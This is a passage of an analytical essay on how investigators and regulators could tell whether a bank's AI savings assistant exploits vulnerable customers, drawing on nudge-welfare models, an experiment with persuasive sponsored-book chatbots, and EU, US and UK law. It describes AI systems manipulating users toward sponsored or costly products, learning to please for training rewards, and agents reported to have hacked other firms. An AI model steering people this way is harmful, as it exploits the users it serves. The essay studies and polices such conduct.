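But experts' needs may differ from other people's, and savings are worse than aspirin in this respect. A pharmacist's headache is much like anyone else's, whereas an actuary probably has a secure job and a good pension. Suppose 70% of the experts hold Fund X. Two thirds of them have a second pension, and 90% of these experts hold the fund, compared with 30% of the experts without one. If only one in six of the less numerate customers has a second pension, the figure to aim for is

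$\tfrac{1}{6} \times 90\% + \tfrac{5}{6} \times 30\% = 40\%$

Suppose the assistant raises the share of less numerate customers who invest in Fund X from 30% to 50%. This looks like help if the benchmark is the experts' 70%, but if it is the corrected 40%, the share has gone from 10 points too low to 10 points too high. The investigator can correct only for differences she has measured, and she may not have data on health, debts, or whether someone's children will need money soon.

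### Were the right people moved?

Even if the share matches the experts' exactly, the assistant may have changed the wrong customers' choices. If it raises the share from 30% to 40%, the additional 10% of customers might be people with a second pension, or people who will need the money in three years. *When Do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?* (Allcott, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) works out when the changes in choices caused by nudges make people better off. Nudges, such as warning labels, influence choices without changing prices or removing options.

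They start with a market for sugary drinks that has two kinds of customer. "Inattentives" ignore their health and drink too much, while "health nuts" already drink the right amount. A warning label reduces average consumption, which seems to be what the authorities wanted, but it makes nobody better off. Inattentives ignore the label too, and health nuts take it so seriously that they give up drinks they would have been right to enjoy.

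The same reasoning can be put in terms of Fund X. Let $\gamma$ be the amount by which a customer overrates Fund X compared with the alternative, in pounds, and let $\tau$ be the amount the assistant adds to her valuation. If she underrates the fund, $\gamma$ is negative. In the simplest version of Allcott and colleagues' model, with no taxes, no profit margins, fixed prices and no distress from the nudge itself, advice helps customers overall if

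$E[(\gamma + \tau)^2] < E[\gamma^2]$

where $E$ is an average over customers. The errors enter as squares because a larger error does damage in two ways. Someone who overrates the fund by £200 instead of £100 buys it by mistake about twice as often, and each mistake costs about twice as much on average.

Suppose numerate customers value the fund correctly and the assistant doesn't affect them, while it adds £80 to less numerate customers' valuations. Whether that helps depends on where they started:

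| Less numerate customers' error before advice | Error after advice | Squared error, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Underrate the fund by £100 | Underrate it by £20 | 10,000, then 400 |
| Underrate the fund by £30 | Overrate it by £50 | 900, then 2,500 |
| Overrate the fund by £100 | Overrate it by £180 | 10,000, then 32,400 |

If customers' true valuations are evenly spread, the effect gap is the same in all three rows. In the top row, the assistant moves exactly the customers who were choosing wrongly, in the right direction and by about the right amount, so the large gap counts in its favour. In the middle row, it moves them in the right direction but too far. In the bottom row, it makes an existing mistake worse, as it would if these customers were already overlooking the fee.

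A small gap can be a bad sign by this standard. Allcott and colleagues tested three labels on sugary drinks: enlarged nutrition facts, a stop-sign warning, and a graphic warning with a picture. Participants chose between sugary and sugar-free drinks at various prices, and the researchers shipped just over a fifth of them a drink they had chosen. All three labels reduced demand for sugary drinks, but more among people whose choices were less biased to begin with. The graphic warning reduced demand more than the nutrition facts did, yet the researchers estimate that it did less good, partly because its effects varied more from person to person and were smaller for more biased consumers.

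These estimates depend on strong assumptions because the researchers had to infer each person's bias from survey questions about nutrition and self-control. The bank would have the same difficulty estimating $\gamma$. The condition also covers benefit and harm regardless of who is responsible, so a well-meant warning label can fail it without exploiting anyone.

### Tell people about the steering and let them reconsider

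Customers may know better than the bank how well a fund suits them. After they choose, the investigator could tell them that the bank earns more from Fund X, show them the fee in pounds over thirty years, and let them switch at no cost within a month. Many less numerate customers should reverse their choice if the assistant exploited them, while most should keep it if the assistant helped them.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and asked each to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 popular titles. The software randomly selected a fifth of the books each person saw to be sponsored. Some participants used a search page that listed sponsored books first. The others used a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models, and the researchers varied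 its instructions.

After choosing, participants could keep the book or take a dollar instead. The researchers then explained the experiment, told them which books had been sponsored, and let them make the decision between the book and the dollar again. The results were as follows:

| How participants chose | Chose a sponsored book | Kept their book, before and after the explanation | Noticed any bias |
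|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 33.1%, then 31.8% | 11.7% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 30.3%, then 27.0% | 10.7% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 37.6%, then 32.4% | 22.3% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 38.8%, then 33.8% | 39.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade subtly | 40.7% | 38.2%, then 33.0% | 14.6% |

The sponsored books were selected at random, so they were no better on average than the others. Yet a chatbot instructed to persuade got 61.2% of people to choose one, nearly three times the rate with search. Replacing search with a chatbot that merely showed sponsored books first made no reliable difference. The instruction to persuade raised the rate by 34 percentage points over that chatbot, which is the sort of comparison the incentive test calls for. Warning people and labelling the sponsored books didn't reduce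 the rate by a statistically significant amount.

The steering strongly affected which book people chose, but few changed their minds after learning about it. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each group that faced a persuasive chatbot, compared with 1.2 points in the search group. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots created genuine conviction and that people largely stood by their choices even after learning about the steering.

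The 5 points are less reassuring than they seem, because most participants had already taken the dollar and had no book to give up. Of the 404 people who talked to the undisguised persuader, about 152 had kept their book, and 26 of these (17%) switched to the dollar. Five people switched the other way. With search, 10 of about 133 people (8%) gave up their book. The published results don't separate people who had chosen a sponsored book from those who hadn't. Readers with an unsponsored book had less reason to give it up, so the rate among those with a sponsored book may well have been higher than 17%.

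Keeping the book also doesn't show that people would have picked it without the chatbot. The alternative was a dollar, while the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. Someone who would have preferred a different novel would still have kept this one if they thought it was worth more than a dollar. A better test of satisfaction would let people swap their book for any of the others they had seen.

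Even a swap might not undo the influence. The persuasive chatbots praised sponsored books and often added caveats to the others or described them flatly. People were more likely to choose the sponsored book when the chatbot did more to play down the alternatives, though this may not have been the cause. A reader who learns which book was sponsored still has only the chatbot's dull descriptions of the others to go on. She may keep her book because she likes it or because she has adopted the chatbot's opinion. The participants also had little time to think, since half finished the whole study within about 11 minutes.

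On the other hand, the steering may not have harmed them much. The catalogue came from lists of the best books of recent years, and the sponsored book was usually one of five that matched the reader's request. Many people were probably happy with a good book they wouldn't otherwise have chosen. The result is weak evidence about Fund X, where following the assistant could cost someone a quarter of their savings.

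It also cannot show whether vulnerable readers reconsidered more than others. Participants reported their age, education and use of AI, but the paper's supplement compares results only between experimental conditions and AI models, not between groups of users. The groups would be too small to compare anyway. Only 129 participants were 65 or older, about 26 in each of the five conditions, and 193 had no education beyond high school, about 39 in each.

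A bank that compared customers by numeracy would face another problem, because a customer who couldn't weigh the fee when she chose the fund may not be able to weigh it when she reconsiders. She may keep Fund X because it suits her or because she still doesn't understand the fee. So the explanation has to be simpler than the original choice, and the investigator should check that customers have understood it before counting a decision to keep the fund as approval.

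Reversals are ambiguous too. Salvi and colleagues attribute the drop after the explanation to people reacting against manipulation, and a customer may give up a good fund out of annoyance at learning that the bank earns a commission on it. The bank could partly address this by telling a random half of customers only the fee in pounds, and telling the other half both the fee and its commission. If many less numerate customers switch after learning only the fee, resentment is a poor explanation, and they seem not to have taken in the cost before.

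### Follow what customers do afterwards

An investigator who can't contact customers can still check the bank's records for possible signs of regret, such as customers cancelling their choices, complaining about them or moving their money elsewhere. These should become more common among less numerate customers after the launch if the assistant exploited them, and stay level or become rarer if it helped them.

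She should count them among everyone who had access to the assistant, not only among those who bought the fund. Suppose that without the assistant, 20 of 100 less numerate customers buy Fund X and one of them cancels within a year. With it, 40 buy and four cancel, so the cancellation rate among buyers rises from 5% to 10%. But if the assistant didn't affect the people who would have bought anyway, three of its 20 additional buyers cancelled, a rate of 15%.

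A lack of complaints is hard to interpret because people have to notice a problem before they can complain about it. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, 14.6% of people who talked to the subtle persuader noticed any bias, hardly more than the 11.7% of people who used search. Customers who can't work out a fee are among the least likely to complain about it, so exploitation could produce fewer complaints from them than from anyone else. They may also stay because leaving is slow or expensive.

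Complaints can also arise without exploitation. If share prices fall by a third in the year after the launch, customers whom the assistant sensibly moved out of cash will be much less happy than those it left in cash. The investigator can partly allow for this by comparing customers who used the assistant with customers who bought similar funds without it. An assistant that makes cancelling easier will also raise the number of cancellations, even if customers have no more regrets than before.

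What people would pay to keep the advice is a more direct measure of their approval. A field experiment listed in E2e's *Working Papers* measured this for home energy reports, letters that encourage households to save energy. After sending some introductory reports, the researchers had recipients choose between further reports and sums of money, with an incentive to answer truthfully. The reports did more good than harm overall, but conventional evaluations overstated the gain sixfold. The bank could offer customers a similar choice after a year with the assistant. However, a customer who has never noticed the fee would pay to keep an assistant that is costing her money, so this test measures approval better than benefit.

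### What a second signal adds

An investigator can extend the earlier probability calculation to two signals. Suppose she starts with a 20% probability that the assistant exploits less numerate customers. The probability of an effect gap as large as the bank's is 70% if the assistant exploits them and 60% if it doesn't. Seeing the gap raises her estimate to 23%.

She then runs the incentive test and finds that the assistant pushes Fund X harder when the bank earns more from it. Suppose this has a probability of 0.6 under exploitation, since some exploitative assistants respond to other rewards, and only 0.05 otherwise. The odds become

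$\frac{0.2}{0.8} \times \frac{0.7}{0.6} \times \frac{0.6}{0.05} = 3.5$

or 3.5 to 1, which is a probability of 78%. Nearly all of the increase comes from the incentive test. If she had never measured the gap, that test alone would have taken her from 20% to 75%. If she had measured the gap and then found no response to incentives, her estimate would have fallen from 23% to 11%.

These probabilities are invented, and multiplying them is valid only if the two signals are independent given each hypothesis. That means that among assistants that exploit people, those that produce a gap must be just as likely as the rest to respond to incentives, and the same must hold among assistants that don't exploit people. This condition could easily fail. For example, if a fund company cut its customers' fees when it raised the bank's commission, an honest assistant might well produce both signals.

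This damage is limited, though. In the least favourable case, every innocent assistant that responds to incentives also produces a gap, so 5% of innocent assistants show both signals. Among exploitative assistants, 70% produce a gap and 60% respond to incentives. These shares add up to 130%, so at least 30% must show both. The odds are then $0.25 \times 0.30 / 0.05$, or 1.5 to 1, and the investigator's estimate is 60% instead of 78%.

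## Would a larger effect on vulnerable users show exploitation in law?

An investigator who puts the probability of exploitation at 60% or 78% still has to connect her evidence to a particular law. The four most relevant to the savings assistant are the EU's AI Act, an older EU directive on unfair selling, the American ban on "abusive" financial practices, and the Consumer Duty, a set of rules for British financial firms. None of them makes a larger effect on vulnerable customers an offence in itself.

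### The AI Act

Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". The exploitation must have the objective or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour, and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The ban covers using such a system as well as selling it, so buying the assistant from a developer wouldn't exempt the bank.

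*EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* treats these as separate conditions that must all be met, and requires a plausible causal link from the exploitation to the changed behaviour and from that behaviour to the harm. The guidelines aren't binding, as the Commission acknowledges in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority on how the Act is interpreted.

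The bank's figures may cover people whom the Commission would not count as vulnerable. It counts cognitive and emotional weaknesses only when they result from belonging to one of the three groups. A 75-year-old woman who can no longer work out a fee because her reasoning has declined would probably qualify, and someone with a learning disability that affects arithmetic might too. A healthy 40-year-old who has always been bad at percentages would not qualify.

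The social and economic category is also narrower than it sounds. Recital 29, in the Act's explanatory preamble, gives people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities as examples. The Commission adds that temporary conditions such as unemployment or heavy debt may count, but it excludes loneliness because anyone can be lonely. The same reasoning seems to exclude haste and most inexperience, unless the inexperience comes from poverty or another listed condition.

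An authority would therefore want the effect gap measured by age, disability or poverty rather than by numeracy. Even a large gap by age might not be enough. If older customers moved further only because more of them kept their savings in cash, their age didn't make them more susceptible to the assistant.

The Commission's guidelines define exploitation as objectively making use of a vulnerability in a harmful way. If biased training data inadvertently leads a system to affect disadvantaged people disproportionately, that should not automatically count as exploitation. But it should count if the system's provider or user knows that it unlawfully discriminates against them and that significant harm is likely, and fails to take appropriate corrective measures.

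Measuring a gap can therefore change the bank's legal position, because the bank can no longer say it didn't know that its poorer customers responded differently. A difference in choices doesn't by itself establish unlawful discrimination or likely harm. But if the bank then finds that these customers are losing money and leaves the assistant running, its defence becomes much weaker.

The choice shift within the protected group matters more for material distortion than the gap between groups does. If the 20-point shift had been among customers over 70, it would show that the assistant led at least 20 in every 100 of them to choose a fund they wouldn't otherwise have chosen, even if younger customers had shifted just as much. But good advice also changes decisions, and the Commission excludes lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and gives people accurate information they can evaluate.

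An authority doesn't have to prove that anyone at the bank intended the distortion. The Commission allows that the objective may be one of the AI system's own "implicit objectives". An assistant that learned to reassure confused customers because training rewarded acceptances could therefore fall under the ban if the other conditions were met.

The gap provides no evidence of significant harm. The Commission considers how severe, widespread and lasting a loss is, and says that a loss may be significant for a vulnerable group even if it wouldn't be for other people. A fee that takes a quarter of someone's retirement savings could plausibly count as significant harm, but the few pence at stake in the two-fund experiment could not. If Fund X is cheap and suits the customers who moved into it, there is no harmful practice to prohibit.

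Some of the most likely violations might produce no gap between vulnerable users and others. One of the Commission's examples of exploitation is an algorithm that targets ads for predatory financial products at people in poor postcodes who are in dire financial trouble. The chatbots that promoted payday loans to nearly everyone who described serious money problems did something similar, and many real users who send such messages might belong to a protected group because of their debts.

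Customers outside the three groups have some protection under Article 5(1)(a), which bans harmful subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The authority would have to identify the technique, and a larger effect on some customers wouldn't reveal it. It might also have to rule out honest error, because the Commission says a chatbot that incidentally states something false may not be using a deceptive technique, particularly if its provider has warned users about its limits and taken precautions.

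### The directive on unfair selling

The 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive applies whether or not a seller uses AI, and it has no threshold of significant harm. Authorities normally judge a practice by its likely effect on an average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. Article 5(3) sets a different test when a practice is likely to distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group who are particularly vulnerable to it because of infirmity, age or credulity, and the trader could reasonably have foreseen this. Authorities must then judge the practice by its effect on the average member of that group.

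Here an effect gap could directly help an authority decide which imaginary customer to consider. If the assistant moved less numerate customers by 20 points and didn't move anyone else, there would be a good argument for judging it from their point of view. Their poor numeracy might count as credulity, and a bank that had measured the gap could hardly call it unforeseeable. The 6-point shift among the other customers makes the argument slightly harder because of the word "only".

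Whichever point of view the authority adopts, it must still decide whether the practice was unfair. The directive's general test requires that the bank fell short of the skill and care customers can reasonably expect ("professional diligence") and that its conduct was likely to distort their decisions materially. The authority would next read what the assistant told customers about the fee. The Commission notes, citing the Court's case law, that even accurate information can mislead through its presentation. It also says the test isn't statistical, so the authority needn't prove that any particular percentage of customers were misled.

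The directive's list of practices that are always unfair protects hurried customers better. It includes falsely stating that an offer is available for only a very limited time in order to rush people into a decision. If the assistant falsely tells customers that a deal on Fund X ends tonight, the authority doesn't need to know whether hurried customers' choices shifted more than anyone else's.

### Unreasonable advantage in the United States

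In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the American Congress made it illegal for providers of consumer financial services to engage in "abusive" practices. A practice is abusive if it materially interferes with consumers' ability to understand a product's terms. It is also abusive if it takes unreasonable advantage of any of the following:

- their lack of understanding of the product's material risks, costs or conditions
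- their inability to protect their own interests in choosing or using it
- their reasonable reliance on the firm to act in their interests.

The definition doesn't list protected groups. A surgeon who is new to borrowing can qualify as easily as a customer who failed the numeracy test, if neither understood what the product cost. An investigator could therefore ask customers to explain the fee instead of comparing groups, because a difference between numeracy groups is only indirect evidence that people misunderstood the fee.

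A bank's assistant could exploit customers' reliance on it without affecting vulnerable customers more than others. If it claims to work for customers while promoting whatever earns the bank most, numerate customers may believe it too.

An effect gap is weak evidence of whether any advantage was unreasonable. The incentive test would be more useful, because it can show whether the advice changes with what the bank earns from it. The statute requires substantial injury for a practice to be "unfair" but doesn't mention it in the definition of "abusive", so the investigator may not need to prove that customers ended up poorer. In this respect the American test is closer to Brenncke's theory than to the three-part definition of exploitation.

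The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the main federal agency for these rules, published guidance on the word "abusive" in 2023 and withdrew it in May 2025, but the statutory test doesn't depend on that guidance. The bureau generally has no power over firms that the Securities and Exchange Commission regulates, so an American version of Fund X might fall under securities law instead. The test would fit better if the assistant were promoting a loan or a savings account with a monthly fee.

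### The Consumer Duty

British rules make the most use of differences between groups. The Consumer Duty, which the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) introduced in July 2023, requires financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. This includes acting in good faith and avoiding foreseeable harm. Firms must also monitor customers' outcomes and check whether some groups, such as customers with characteristics of vulnerability, do worse than others.

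The FCA's guidance on vulnerability covers poor numeracy and low knowledge of financial matters, along with poor health, difficult life events and little capacity to absorb a financial shock. The bank's markers therefore get quite different treatment in the four regimes:

| Marker | AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Unfair practices directive | US "abusive" test | Consumer Duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low numeracy | Only through age, disability or social or economic situation | Possibly, as credulity | If the customer misunderstood the product | Yes |
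| Old age | Yes | Yes | Not by itself | If it brings poor health or low capability |
| Haste | Probably not | No, but false deadlines are illegal | Possibly, as inability to protect one's interests | Not by itself |
| Inexperience | Rarely | Possibly, as credulity | If the customer misunderstood the product | Yes, as low knowledge |

However, firms monitor outcomes, and a gap in outcomes is not the same as a gap in effects. Suppose that before the launch, 30% of less numerate customers and 10% of the others held an overpriced fund. A year later the figures are 22% and 8%, and nothing but the assistant has changed. The bank's monitoring would correctly show that less numerate customers still do worse. Yet the assistant moved 8% of them out of the bad fund, compared with 2% of the others, and switching it off would widen the gap in outcomes.

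Monitoring can also miss harm. If the assistant raised the share of less numerate customers who held the overpriced fund from 5% to 15%, and 15% of other customers had held it all along, a bank that compared only this year's figures would see no difference between the groups.

If the FCA saw the 20 and the 6, it would probably ask the bank what happened to the customers who moved, whether they now pay more in fees, whether the bank tested if less numerate people understood the assistant's explanation, and what it did when it saw the figures. The FCA wouldn't first need to decide whether the bank had exploited customers or made an honest mistake. A bank that leaves customers in an unsuitable fund because its assistant uses an old list of fees may be failing to avoid foreseeable harm, even if it gains nothing. The good-faith rule is closer to an accusation of exploitation, since the FCA's examples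 of bad faith include exploiting customers' behavioural biases to create demand for a product.

### Enough to investigate, not enough to convict

Regulators can reasonably open an inquiry on evidence far too weak to justify a fine. Suppose a regulator supervises 100 banks' assistants, 10 of which exploit less numerate customers. With the earlier probabilities, a gap like the bank's would appear in 8 of those 10 and in 63 of the other 90. If the regulator treated the gap as proof of exploitation, it would wrongly punish 63 banks and miss two whose assistants did exploit customers.

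Investigating all 71 assistants with a gap would mean some time and paperwork for the innocent banks, and could expose the other eight. If an inquiry costs £100,000 and would prevent £5 million of losses when it uncovers exploitation, it is worth opening whenever the chance of uncovering exploitation is above 2%. At these figures, the regulator also has reason to investigate assistants without a gap. The gap helps it only a little in deciding where to start.

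### Enforcement so far

No authority appears to have brought a case under Article 5(1)(b) that relied on a difference between groups, and no case about exploited vulnerabilities seems to have become public by early December 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that no authority had announced any enforcement of the AI Act's first bans about a year after they began to apply in February 2025. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) describes two more bans that the EU has added, but they concern sexual imagery made without consent and child sexual abuse material.

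European authorities have used the Act for other purposes. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, asking about copyright, training data and the safety of general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other firms. National authorities, rather than the AI Office, would normally handle a savings assistant that a bank built on another company's model.

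The closest case involving a vulnerable group came under data protection law. In July 2026 the Italian data protection authority ruled against the company behind Character.AI, a service that lets people chat with invented characters. Mondaq's *When AI Meets Children* describes failures of transparency, such as a privacy notice that stayed in English for more than a year after the Italian launch. These findings don't depend on whether the chatbots influenced children more than adults.

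Statistics about groups have a longer record in discrimination law. In 2013, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Justice Department reached a $98 million settlement with the American car lender Ally, which let dealers add to borrowers' interest rates and keep part of the proceeds. The agencies alleged that more than 235,000 minority borrowers had paid higher rates than similar white borrowers. The unequal price was itself the alleged wrong, so the agencies didn't have to show that dealers had taken advantage of anyone's cognitive limits. But in April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects alone.
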